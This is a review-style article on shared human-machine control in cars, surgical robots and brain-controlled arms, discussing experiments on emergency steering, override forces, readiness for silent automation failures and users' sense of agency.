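In Scheidemann and colleagues' system, the robot walks with a learned policy, but a conventional controller with an explicit model of the robot moves the arm and keeps it from hitting the robot's body. In the home tests, the user could cancel everything the robot was doing by pressing a button with his chin.

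## Who should prevail when person and machine disagree

Few shared control systems settle disagreements as simply as the Cybathlon robot's chin button. Drivers can usually overpower a steering motor, except in some emergencies, but a bone-cutting robot stops the surgeon at a boundary. The Pittsburgh robot arm takes over nearly all of the hand's movement just before a grasp. Some training robots deliberately let learners make mistakes.

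Who should prevail depends on who is more likely to be wrong, how quickly a mistake does harm, and whether the person can override the machine at all. A driver may notice things the car's sensors miss, such as a child about to step off the kerb, and a steering error can cause a crash within a second or two, so the driver needs to be able to correct the steering at once. In an emergency, however, the lack of time favours the machine, because the driver may not react before the collision.

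In bone surgery, the mistake to guard against is a slip of the surgeon's hand, since the surgeon had time to think before approving the plan. Nobody can put back bone that the cutter has removed, whereas an unnecessary stop usually only delays the operation. With a brain-controlled arm, the decoder's errors may be larger than the gap between the arm's fingers and the cup the user is reaching for, and the user cannot physically resist the machine.

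Training is an exception to the rule that whoever is right should prevail. The learner is usually wrong but has to make mistakes to learn, and most mistakes in a simulator or clinic do no harm.

### Emergency steering with correct and faulty automation

Steering around an obstacle often works better than braking at higher speeds when a collision is less than about two seconds away. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested how much authority drivers should keep while a machine steers around an obstacle. They assigned 48 people aged 20 to 30 to three groups of 16, and each person drove a simulated car at a fixed 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane and stopped, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation steered left around it.

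In the first group, the machine had full control during the swerve. Drivers could feel the steering wheel turning, but their own steering had no effect on the car. The other two groups had haptic shared control, with a motor stiffness of 0.32 newton-metres per degree for strong sharing and 0.10 for weak sharing.

The automation handled eight obstacles correctly for every driver, then failed without warning on the last trial. For half of each group it did nothing when an obstacle appeared (an idle failure), and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic when the lane ahead was clear (an adversarial failure).

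| Collisions | Full machine control | Strong sharing | Weak sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct automation | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Idle automation | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Adversarial automation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, the driver's influence caused every collision. Startled drivers tend to resist a wheel that turns by itself, and the weaker the motor, the more often they disrupted the swerve. When the automation was adversarial, weak sharing did significantly better than either alternative. Strong sharing was hardly better than no control, and drivers in that group said they had recognised the fault but could not overpower the motor in time. When the automation was idle, the differences were not statistically significant.

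The experiment's design determined two of the results for full machine control. The engineers had programmed a path around every obstacle, and nobody could stop the car when it swerved the wrong way. The researchers had also told participants that the automation would always help, which probably made the faults harder to catch. They found no significant difference in how quickly drivers took over again after the swerve, although they had expected those with no control during it to be slower.

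Full machine control also requires the car to ignore the driver's steering. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested a system that took control of the steering wheel while the driver was still holding it. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. Drivers hit 1.8% of obstacles with haptic shared control, 3% with an autopilot they could switch off by pressing a button, and 6.7% when the machine took control of the wheel.

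The three designs did not differ significantly overall, but they did for obstacles that drivers could not see. Drivers hit 19 of these 66 obstacles when the machine took over the steering, compared with 3 under haptic sharing and 4 with the autopilot. They may have resisted a swerve that they saw no reason for, or steered back too soon when the machine released the wheel, so a strong motor doesn't guarantee that the machine prevails.

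### The collision calculation

In the 2022 debate, de Winter used the results for correct and adversarial automation to argue for full machine control. De Winter and colleagues suppose that the automation acts correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies and adversarially in the other 1%. With strong sharing, the expected number of collisions is

990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55

The first row of the table gives their results for all three designs, and the other rows repeat the calculation for less reliable automation.

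| Automation correct | Full machine control | Strong sharing | Weak sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

De Winter says that full machine control would still cause the fewest crashes if the automation were only 75% reliable. That is correct, but the margin is just four collisions in 1,000. Below about 73% reliability, weak sharing does best.

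The calculation treats adversarial swerves as a fraction of emergencies. In the experiment, however, the adversarial swerve happened on a clear stretch of road, when there was no emergency. A real car has the opportunity to make that mistake during every minute of driving. It makes more sense to count false swerves separately. For every 1,000 real emergencies that the automation handles correctly, plus F false swerves, the expected collisions are

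full machine control: F

strong sharing: 47 + 0.875 × F

weak sharing: 227 + 0.375 × F

Weak sharing is the best choice once F exceeds about 360, or roughly one false swerve for every three real emergencies. Suppose a driver needs an emergency swerve once in 200,000 kilometres. Full machine control is then best only if the car makes a false swerve less than once in about 550,000 kilometres. A good system might achieve that, but we can't conclude that it does from its being right in 99% of emergencies.

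The experiment may also make full machine control look worse than it is, because every false swerve led into oncoming traffic, whereas on a quiet road many would hit nothing. With only eight trials, the three collisions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Depending on that rate, weak sharing becomes better than full machine control at anywhere from about 250 false swerves to more than 900. De Winter's conclusion holds for a machine that almost never swerves without cause, but the experiment cannot show how rare false swerves would have to be.

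### Passing a parked car

Most disagreements on the road are much milder. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2022 test-track study that Petermeijer carried out with the other two debaters. The automation steered close to a parked car, and drivers wanted more room. The researchers used the same control algorithm for traded and shared control, so the two differed only in how they resolved the disagreement.

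With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over, and then steered manually. With haptic shared control, they could move the car further out while the automation stayed on, but they felt it pushing back. Drivers preferred haptic shared control, but the 2022 article gives no ratings or number of participants, so it is hard to tell how strong the preference was. The disagreement was also brief and predictable, since drivers could see the parked car and knew what they wanted to do.

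Pushing against the machine still has drawbacks. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used simulated overtaking to compare haptic sharing with a form of traded control in which the machine gave way completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres. The 24 drivers' peak force was lower with sharing, but the researchers found no difference in how much driver and machine opposed each other on average. The more the two opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Several drivers complained about the resistance.

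Guidance can also shift a driver's path without an obvious struggle. *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* describes an experiment in which drivers had to avoid a stationary car just after automated driving ended. With haptic guidance, they left more distance in front of them but passed closer to the car's side. The guidance seemed to make it slightly harder for them to take the path they preferred.

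One remedy is to weaken the machine's input when it conflicts with the driver's. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, designed lane-keeping assistance that did this when the driver appeared to intend a different course. It could also switch to following the lane the driver was moving into. Drivers changed lanes smoothly, and the assistance still improved lane keeping.

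Assist-as-needed training does the opposite, with the robot pushing harder if a learner keeps departing from the target. Both rules are reasonable in their settings, because a driver who keeps pushing probably has a reason, while a patient who keeps missing probably lacks strength or skill. But a patient who has found a different, workable way to lift a cup will also meet growing resistance, because the software counts any departure from its target as an error.

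### Misplaced boundaries and the wrong object

A surgical robot can stop the surgeon in the wrong place if its registration, the match between scan and patient, is inaccurate. Suppose the planned cut ends 2 millimetres short of a ligament, and a registration error moves the boundary 3 millimetres towards it. The cutter can then go 1 millimetre into the ligament before the robot resists. If the error is in the other direction, the robot stops the surgeon 3 millimetres too early, leaving bone where the implant should go.

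If the robot's boundary stops the surgeon too early, the surgeon will probably notice because the cut looks unfinished. A boundary that is too far out is more dangerous because it produces no conflict: the surgeon can move freely, just as with a correct boundary, and has to spot the error by eye. Giving the surgeon more power to override the robot would not prevent an injury caused by this error.

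A brain-controlled arm that infers the wrong goal can move the hand towards the wrong object. Suppose the user reaches for a cup at the back of a table and the hand passes close to another cup. Once the hand enters the zone around the nearer cup, the Pittsburgh software begins to steer towards it. Halfway into the zone, the user has a quarter of the control, so a command to move sideways at 10 centimetres per second contributes only 2.5 centimetres per second, and the software may be steering the other way.

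The Pittsburgh engineers gave the robot more authority near the object because the user's signal was too imprecise for the grasp. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, chose the reverse for a factory task. A robot had to put a peg into a hole whose exact position it did not know. The operator could see the real hole through a camera and guided the peg with a handle. The machine's share of control was

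machine's share = 1 − probability of failure

The probability of failure rose as the peg approached the place where the hole was supposed to be. If the uncertainty in that position has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the formula gives these shares:

| Distance to the expected position | Machine's share |
|---|---|
| 30 mm | 99.9% |
| 20 mm | 98% |
| 10 mm | 84% |
| 0 mm | 50% |

The handle also pulled less strongly towards the machine's path as the machine's share of control fell, so the operator could feel when to take charge. Together, the operator and robot tolerated errors in the hole's position more than five times as large as the robot could handle alone.

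The two designs look contradictory, but both give authority to the party with more accurate information about where the hand should go, which is the robot near the cup and the operator near the hole. Distance to the goal is therefore a poor basis for assigning authority unless the designer also considers what information each party has at that distance.

### Ways to override the machine

UNECE's 50-newton limit on the force needed to override emergency steering corresponds to a torque of 9.5 newton-metres on a steering wheel 38 centimetres across. In the Michigan experiment, a driver would reach this limit only when the driver's and machine's target steering angles differed by about 30 degrees with the strong setting, or about 90 degrees with the weak one.

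The 50-newton limit on force ensures that a driver is strong enough to override the system, but not that the driver has time to do so. Carmakers and their suppliers tested the limit on a bench, and OICA, the carmakers' international association, reports that every participant found it easy to handle. But those participants were probably ready to push, whereas the Michigan drivers had about a second to recognise a fault, decide to resist and overcome the motor.

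A system that takes too much force to override is also unpleasant to use. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, which presents research by the Australasian safety programme ANCAP, lists a high override force among the signs of poor design, along with large or sudden steering corrections. But if a system is very easy to override, a startled driver can cancel a correct swerve.

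A surgeon can stop a hand-guided robot by letting go, which is usually safe because the robot does not continue the cut alone. Cutting past a misplaced boundary is harder. With a boundary stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, forcing the tool 3 millimetres further would take 60 newtons, which is more than a carmaker may require of a driver and would make a precise cut difficult. A better response is to stop, touch the probe to a known point on the bone, and repeat the registration if the position on the screen is wrong. If that fails, the surgeon has to release the constraint or finish with conventional instruments, as surgeons did when ROBODOC failed. The trials of knee and hip robots mainly compared finished joints and patients' recovery, so they give little idea of how often surgeons disagree with a boundary.

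The user of the Pittsburgh arm regains full control by steering the hand out of the assistance zone. Downey and colleagues recorded one participant moving away from the wrong object after the software had selected it. Moving away is much harder close to the object, but the user can still refuse to close the hand. After a grasp, the software ignores brief commands to let go. This prevents accidental drops, but a user holding the wrong object must keep up the command to open the hand.

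Neither participant said the assistance interfered with what they wanted to do. But they had been told to pick up particular cubes, so their intentions nearly always matched what the software was built to help with. Downey and colleagues suggest letting users turn the assistance off, through brain signals or an ordinary switch, for times when they want to push an object instead of grasping it.

In training, the learner can usually stop and try again, but a patient strapped into a robot may not be able to pull free. The robot therefore needs a force limit and a reliable stop button.

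### When each side should prevail

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Let w be the probability that the machine is wrong when the two disagree. Let Hm be the harm if the machine prevails when it is wrong, and Hp the harm if the person does. The machine should prevail when

w × Hm < (1 − w) × Hp

The probability w that the machine is wrong when it and the driver disagree can differ greatly from its overall error rate. Suppose 10 of a machine's 1,000 swerves are wrong, and drivers resist 9 of those 10. If they also resist 100 of the 990 correct swerves because they are startled, the machine is wrong in 9 of 109 disagreements, or about 8%. If they resist only 3 correct swerves, it is wrong in 9 of 12, or 75%. If wrongly overriding the driver and wrongly yielding do equal harm, the machine should prevail over the first group of drivers and yield to the second. Showing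 drivers why the car is swerving could therefore change who should have authority, by making them less likely to resist correct swerves.

In ordinary driving, the person should be able to prevail, because there is usually time to act on what the driver has noticed. Full machine control is defensible when a person could not react in time and the machine almost never intervenes without cause. Automatic braking meets these conditions more easily than automatic steering. De Winter and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to establish that a crash is imminent and that hard braking is the best response. An unnecessary swerve can also put the car in front of oncoming traffic, while unnecessary braking leaves it in its lane.

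A hard surgical boundary is defensible if the robot only blocks movement, a pause is safe, and the surgeon can check where the boundary is. It is harder to justify when soft tissue has moved since the scan, or when bleeding requires the surgeon to act immediately in an area the robot has closed off.

For a brain-controlled arm, the machine can reasonably control the final approach if the user has clearly chosen the object and can still refuse the grasp. When only the user knows exactly where the tool should go, the user should have more authority. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for cars, with a steering wheel that is stiff when the automation's confidence is high and soft when it is low. This would help with faults that the machine can detect, but if the automation is wrong and its confidence is high, the wheel would resist the driver most strongly just when the driver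 needs to override it.

Learners should prevail, even when they are wrong, as long as their mistakes do little harm and they can try again. In a simulator, a steering system helps novices learn by letting them drift wide, but on a public road it has to intervene before the car leaves its lane.

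## Does taking part keep people ready for machine failures?

The power to override a machine helps only if the person notices that the machine is wrong. Much of the case for shared control rests on the claim that people who keep acting notice failures sooner than people who only watch. In the debate by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink wants drivers to keep steering for this reason, but Petermeijer warns that drivers who steer may still be "hands-on" but "mind-off".

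The claim that taking part keeps people ready matters most for silent failures, in which the machine stops working properly without warning. Drivers then have to notice the problem themselves and have very little time to respond. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) points out that faulty perception can cause such failures, and a car that has misread the road is unlikely to warn the driver.

In *Highly Automated Driving*, van Dintel (2019) lists four things a driver must do to take over: look at the road, understand the situation and choose a response, get hands and feet to the controls, and carry out the response. Shared control saves time reaching the controls because the driver's hands are already on the wheel. If the wheel pulls the wrong way, that may also draw the driver's eyes back to the road. But a driver holding the wheel may still not understand what is happening.

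### Ten drivers and a failure in a bend

Supporters of shared control often cite a small experiment by Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), reported in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*. Ten people used a sidestick to steer a simulated car along a winding two-way road, each at several levels of automation. At one level, strong forces on the stick kept the car in its lane, and the driver only had to add a little force in bends and to accelerate. At another, the car drove itself and the driver could let go.

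The automation failed in a bend at the end of each person's last run. The five people who were sharing control at the time all stayed on the road, though some strayed briefly into the oncoming lane. The other five, who were in the fully automated car, all left the road.

If the two designs were equally safe, a split this complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But with only five successes, the true failure rate under shared control could still be as high as about 45%. Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise using it with caution.

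In the 2022 debate, Abbink describes the failure as silent, but in the original experiment an acoustic signal alerted drivers to it. The result therefore suggests that drivers who share control respond better to an alarm, but it isn't evidence that they notice a fault without one.

The two groups differed in more than hand position. When given a visual search task, people completed an average of 6.6 searches in manual driving and 35.2 in the fully automated car. Drivers in the automated car had to find the stick, but they may also have been thinking about something else.

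### When the steering help disappears

In an experiment published in 2015, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested what happens when a car's support fails without warning. They compared continuous guidance with help that comes only when the driver strays too far. De Winter had argued for the second kind so that drivers would not come to depend on constant support.

Each of 32 drivers made five simulator runs of just over seven minutes, at a fixed 100 km/h on a 3.6-metre-wide road without traffic. One run was manual, and two had continuous guidance, one at normal strength and one at double strength. In the other two, the motor acted only when the software predicted that the car would be more than half a metre from the lane centre. In one of these runs, it stopped once the predicted distance fell below half a metre, and in the other it continued until the distance fell below 10 centimetres.

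Near the end of every assisted run, the motor stopped helping 41 metres, or about a second and a half, before a right-hand bend. Drivers knew the help might fail, but not when. The table gives averages across drivers, in metres from the lane centre.

| Type of help | Average distance before the failure | Largest distance in an identical bend before the failure | Largest distance in the bend after the failure |
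|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Only when straying, stopping early | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Only when straying, back towards the centre | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

In the 2022 debate, De Winter quotes the manual and continuous figures from the first column as evidence that sharing control brings only modest gains. The last column is more relevant to Abbink's claim. It shows that the more accurately people drove with help, the further they strayed once the help stopped. They strayed significantly further than in the manual run only after the strong guidance, and they recovered quickly.

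The researchers judged these errors less dangerous than driving without continuous help. At their worst moment after the strong guidance failed, drivers were an average of 3.7 seconds from crossing the lane edge, compared with 2.5 seconds in manual driving. However, the manual figure is the worst moment in six and a half minutes of driving, while the other is the worst in only about 14 seconds. In the same bend, manual drivers were an average of 5.2 seconds from the edge at their worst moment, so the failure did reduce the safety margin.

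Continuous guidance did make its failure easier to notice. Drivers usually said after the run that they had felt it stop. Most could not have noticed when the other kind of help stopped, because it had seldom acted. This supports Abbink's view that people can tell whether the machine is working by feeling it work. It also shows that people can notice a failure and still steer badly for the next few seconds.

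Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance just before it failed tended to stray towards the inside of the bend, probably because they were still pushing against a force that had disappeared. Active involvement can therefore cause errors, at least briefly. The experiment did not include drivers who only supervised, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the obstacle

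Some of the strongest evidence for the "mind-off" reply comes from three test-track experiments described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In these experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to act to avoid hitting.

Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

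Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Their study also involved 76 drivers on a test track, apparently the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

By contrast, in a simulator study of 91 people, De Winter and other researchers found that participants who supervised the automation with a hand on the wheel responded better than those who supervised it with their hands off. But supervising made people more distracted and more likely to miss hazards than driving did. The researchers divided the participants among several conditions, so each comparison rests on fairly few people.

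In other conditions of that study, the person drove and the machine took over only when an eye tracker detected distraction. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the machine monitors the driver and acts as the backup. People do not have to watch a system that rarely requires them to intervene, but the arrangement still depends on the tracker detecting distraction correctly.

These results don't directly refute the case for haptic sharing, because a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while the car steers is not necessarily helping to steer. They do weaken the case for using hands on the wheel as a measure of readiness. In a study of hands-free driving, the German car industry's association, VDA, separates the concern that drivers may pay less attention from the concern that they may lose time getting their hands back to the wheel.

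Feeling the machine's actions seems to help people stay ready for its failures. In a thesis on simulated automated driving, Spiessl measured how quickly people responded to the automation's errors, how many they missed and how often they intervened without cause. Forces on the steering wheel improved error recognition. Of the other tasks people did while the car drove, those that demanded active engagement affected error recognition most. A phone or a conversation may therefore draw a driver's attention away from haptic feedback.

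The Michigan emergency-steering experiment came closer to testing the effect of participation itself. When the automation did not respond to an obstacle, fewer drivers crashed with weak sharing than with full machine control, as Abbink would predict. However, the groups were too small to rule out chance.

### Handing back control by degrees

*SAE Level-3 Automation* (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few direct comparisons of shared and traded control. According to its published summary, shared control led to better safety and driver performance, but van Dintel's earlier thesis supports a narrower conclusion.

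In the thesis, 30 people sat in a moving simulator and played *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. A beep and a flashing icon signalled them to take over five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary car. With traded control, the car gave the driver all the steering as soon as they intervened. With shared control, it kept applying guiding forces while the driver changed lane.

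The 600 take-overs included four collisions with traded control and one with shared control. This difference is not evidence that sharing prevented collisions, because all five drivers reacted too late and the two designs were identical until a driver reacted. A logging error also shortened the warning from seven seconds to five in 45 of the traded-control trials. Reaction times, about two seconds after the shorter warning, did not differ significantly between the two designs.

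Sharing did improve the manoeuvre that followed. Drivers moved out of the way of the stationary car earlier, steered more steadily and had lower sideways acceleration. However, *Transitioning back from SAE-L3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* reports that in the same experiment they passed closer to the car's side. One likely reason is that the software always planned a four-second lane change. A driver who took two seconds to react to a five-second warning had only three seconds left, so the guided lane change was still unfinished when they reached the stationary car.

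With every design, the drivers had been playing a game before the beep, so the experiment tested how a car should return control, not whether drivers who had been steering all along would have been better prepared to take over.

Two newer comparisons, the overtaking study by George and colleagues and Petermeijer's test with the parked car, examined disagreements between driver and automation, not how soon a driver notices a silent failure.

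### More reliable machines, harder failures

The lumberjack hypothesis is that better automation makes its failures harder to handle, just as taller trees fall harder. De Winter and colleagues take this hypothesis from Wickens. They also cite an experiment in which drivers braked later in a critical situation if the automation had always worked than if it had worked half the time.

The 2015 steering experiment also fits the hypothesis, since stronger help produced better lane keeping before the failure and larger errors after it. This is a difficulty for Abbink, because the effect occurred even though shared control kept the driver's hands involved. The gentler guidance reduced the effect.

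A more reliable machine fails less often, so the car may be no more dangerous overall even if each failure is harder to handle. Suppose a manufacturer improves a system in stages, and drivers catch a smaller share of its failures as they come to trust it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Failures per million km | Share that drivers fail to catch | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
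| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The first improvement doubles the number of crashes, because the share of failures that drivers miss rises faster than the failure rate falls. Later improvements reduce crashes even when drivers no longer catch anything, because the share they miss cannot exceed 100% while the failure rate keeps falling. Abbink's concern applies to the second row, whereas de Winter expects technology to move cars towards the last. Neither can tell which row a real car is in without knowing how often its automation fails and how many of those failures drivers catch.

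### Crashes on real roads

De Winter and colleagues cite a 2022 study of people using partial automation in their daily driving, who reported unnecessary braking and even silent failures. Drivers in the study also felt comfortable doing other things while the automation was on.

US investigators have found similar behaviour before fatal crashes. Their reports on cases involving Tesla and Uber vehicles list distraction and overreliance on automation among the key causes. In one early case, a partially automated car hit the side of a truck after its driver reportedly ignored several warnings to hold the wheel. De Winter replies that the investigators also found other causes, including a truck driver who failed to give way and a damaged crash barrier.

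These investigations show that inattentive supervision can contribute to deaths, but they cannot measure how often drivers are ready, because they cover only failures that ended in a crash. If a driver corrects the steering in time, there is no crash to investigate, and the driver may not realise that the automation had failed. To measure readiness, researchers would need to count the failures that drivers caught as well as those they missed.

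Carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies in the US between July 2021 and May 2022. That total means little without the distance driven. Even a rate per kilometre would be hard to interpret, because drivers tend to use automation when the road is easy, and cars that have it may also be newer, with better brakes, headlights or emergency systems.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had this problem with the Nissan Rogue, whose lower crash rate it could not attribute to partial automation. Comparing brands whose systems share steering with brands whose systems switch off would add further differences, such as how they monitor drivers and whether they allow hands-free driving. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would need to vary the steering design while keeping the car, the roads and the type of driver the same.

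### Surgeons and users of brain-controlled arms

A surgeon who guides a robot by hand takes part throughout the cut but may not feel every error. Faulty steering guidance usually pulls the driver the wrong way, but a surgeon feels no warning when the robot's boundary is too far out.

When ROBODOC broke down during a hip operation, surgeons could finish the work by hand, but they found the torn tendons only when they reoperated. Trials of hand-guided knee robots do not show whether a surgeon holding the tool would have noticed such damage sooner, because they measured alignment and recovery, not how quickly surgeons detected faults.

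People who use a brain-controlled arm have a strong reason to watch it closely, but noticing a failure is not enough if they cannot do the task without assistance. In the Pittsburgh study, neither participant could do the task reliably alone. The researchers switched the assistance off only between blocks of trials, so the study measured how well participants performed without it but did not test how they would react to a sudden failure in the middle of a reach. For such users, an arm that stops safely when its assistance fails may be more useful than one that returns full control.

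### Simple roads and complicated ones

Petermeijer proposes trading control on simple roads and sharing it on moderately complicated ones. Van Dintel's results fit the first part fairly well. On a straight motorway with at least five seconds' warning, people avoided a collision in 595 of 600 take-overs, even though they had been playing a game. Flemisch's results on a winding road fit the second part, though the experiment had only ten participants.

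The test-track crashes are harder to reconcile with the proposal. Following one car around a track is a simple task, yet more than a quarter of drivers hit an object in plain view. The important difference from van Dintel's motorway may be that these drivers received no signal to take over. Petermeijer argues that complexity matters because it affects how early a machine can detect trouble, but a machine can also miss something on a simple road.

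The two experiments give a rough idea of how much a warning could matter. Suppose drivers crash in 5 of every 600 failures that the car announces in time, and in 21 of every 76 that it does not. If a is the share of failures announced in time, the average probability of a crash per failure is

a × 5/600 + (1 − a) × 21/76

| Failures announced in time | Crashes per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 142 |
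| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 100% | 8 |

The inputs come from different tasks and kinds of automation, so the totals are not predictions for a real car. But they show why rare silent failures can account for most of the risk. When the car announces 90% of failures, the 10% it doesn't announce still cause nearly four-fifths of the crashes.

In that case, shared control would be safer only if its drivers crashed in fewer than 35 of 1,000 failures of the same kinds. Flemisch's five successes are far too few to establish this. Researchers would have to surprise about 85 drivers with one failure each, and see no crashes, to be reasonably confident that the rate was lower. If the car announced 99% of failures, they would need about 270 drivers. They could use fewer drivers by repeating the failure with each one, but drivers who have been surprised once will probably be watching for the next failure.

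De Winter and colleagues recommend using identical software for both designs and testing it in both simple and complex surroundings. None of the failure experiments described here followed both recommendations, and none included dense city traffic. Petermeijer expects drivers to do best there by switching off even shared control, but that part of the proposal remains untested.

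## Does better performance weaken the sense of control?

People sometimes turn down assistance that works. Drivers switch off systems that would keep them in their lane, and some users of robot arms prefer to steer the arm themselves even though the robot would do it better. They seem to miss the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action. How much control people feel can differ from how much authority they have. A driver who could overpower the motor may still feel that the car is steering, and a computer user may feel in control of a cursor even when half their commands have no effect on it.

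One view is that assistance increases control whenever it achieves the user's goal, because control over results is what matters. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not move the blocks without the copilot, so on this view it took no control away from him. The opposing view is that people value doing things themselves and feel less in control whenever they can see the machine acting.

Psychologists have explanations for how assistance could either weaken or strengthen the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens, and a mismatch weakens the sense of agency. Assistance that changes the user's movement should therefore weaken it. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) adds a second process, in which people who reach their goal infer that they must have been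 in control. Assistance that helps them reach it should therefore strengthen their sense of agency.

### Ratings and judged intervals

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants, after a task, to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Ratings suit long, continuous movements, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may give the answer they think the researcher expects. A high rating may also mean only that the task went well.

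The other common measure is indirect. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the time between them. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when their own action caused the tone. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator experiment in which the computer gradually took over more of the work of avoiding another aircraft. As it did so, participants judged the interval between the final key press and the feedback to be longer.

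*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a similar test by Coyle and colleagues, in which a computer helped people move a mouse to a target. The interval still seemed short with mild help, but much less so with medium or high help.

A short interval estimate may show that someone perceived a causal link without showing that they felt responsible for it. The interval also seems shorter when people watch someone else act, according to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* More recent work reviewed in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* suggests that the effect depends on seeing a cause and its result, not on intending the action. The method also requires a distinct action and a distinct effect, which steering a car along a bend does not provide.

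### Help that people do not notice

Wen and colleagues asked 17 students to guide a moving dot into a square with two keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored any key press that would turn the dot away from the square. It ignored 31.5% to 50.4% of key presses, depending on the delay, and only one student noticed.

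At the two longer delays, students felt more in control with this help than without it, but at 100 milliseconds their ratings did not change. Wen and colleagues think that with a short delay people can compare each key press with its result, so they rely less on how well they did. But the help did not make students significantly faster at that delay either, so they had little improvement to take credit for.

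In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) varied hidden help in smaller steps. Two groups of 30 able-bodied adults used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while the computer removed a fixed percentage of their error.

| Automation | Error on screen if the user is 100 pixels off | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher |
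| 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference |
| 80% to 90% | 20 to 10 pixels | No significant difference |
| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower |

People could therefore lose 90% of their influence over the error without feeling significantly less in control than they did unaided. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain the feeling of control, but they doubt that the 90% threshold applies to every task.

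The help may not need to be secret. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people knew about the help and still felt more in control with it. But the feeling of control can also be false. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, told participants that a moving circle would often stop by itself, whatever key they pressed. Participants still felt more responsible for stopping the circle if it flashed when they pressed the key.

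### When the robot's help is obvious

An experiment with a robot arm found the opposite. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people from a university's general volunteer pool to grasp a small can with a joystick-controlled arm. The software combined the user's direction with the direct route to the can, and the robot's share ranged from 0 to 1. The joystick set the speed, so even at 1 the arm moved only when the user moved the joystick.

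People felt less in control as the robot's share of control rose, while the arm's path became shorter. They could usually tell two grasps apart when the robot's share differed by at least 0.2. Across trials, higher ratings of control went with longer, less efficient paths, with a correlation of 0.52. The robot's share affected both, so this correlation does not show that efficiency itself reduces the sense of control.

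Collier and colleagues suggest that the user's sense of control depends on the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes. If the user and the robot command equal speeds, the angles are as follows.

| Robot's share | User aims 20° away from the robot's route | User aims 90° away from the robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5° | 18° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 45° |
| 0.75 | 15° | 72° |
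| 1 | 20° | 90° |

A user who wants to go the same way as the robot loses little even when the robot fully determines the direction. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of the experiments with hidden help. Wen's program blocked only commands that led away from a goal the student wanted to reach, whereas a robot that always follows the shortest path may override a user who is taking a reasonable detour.

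Collier's participants could also set the robot's share of control with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, but 0.5 was the dial's default, which may have influenced them. People did not change the setting during the grasp in two-thirds of trials. They chose nearly full robot control in about 20% of trials and no help in about 5%, so feeling less in control did not stop them from choosing help.

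### Preferences of people with disabilities

Those volunteers could have picked up the can by hand. People who depend on a robot arm have more to gain from automation, but several studies found that they wanted less of it.

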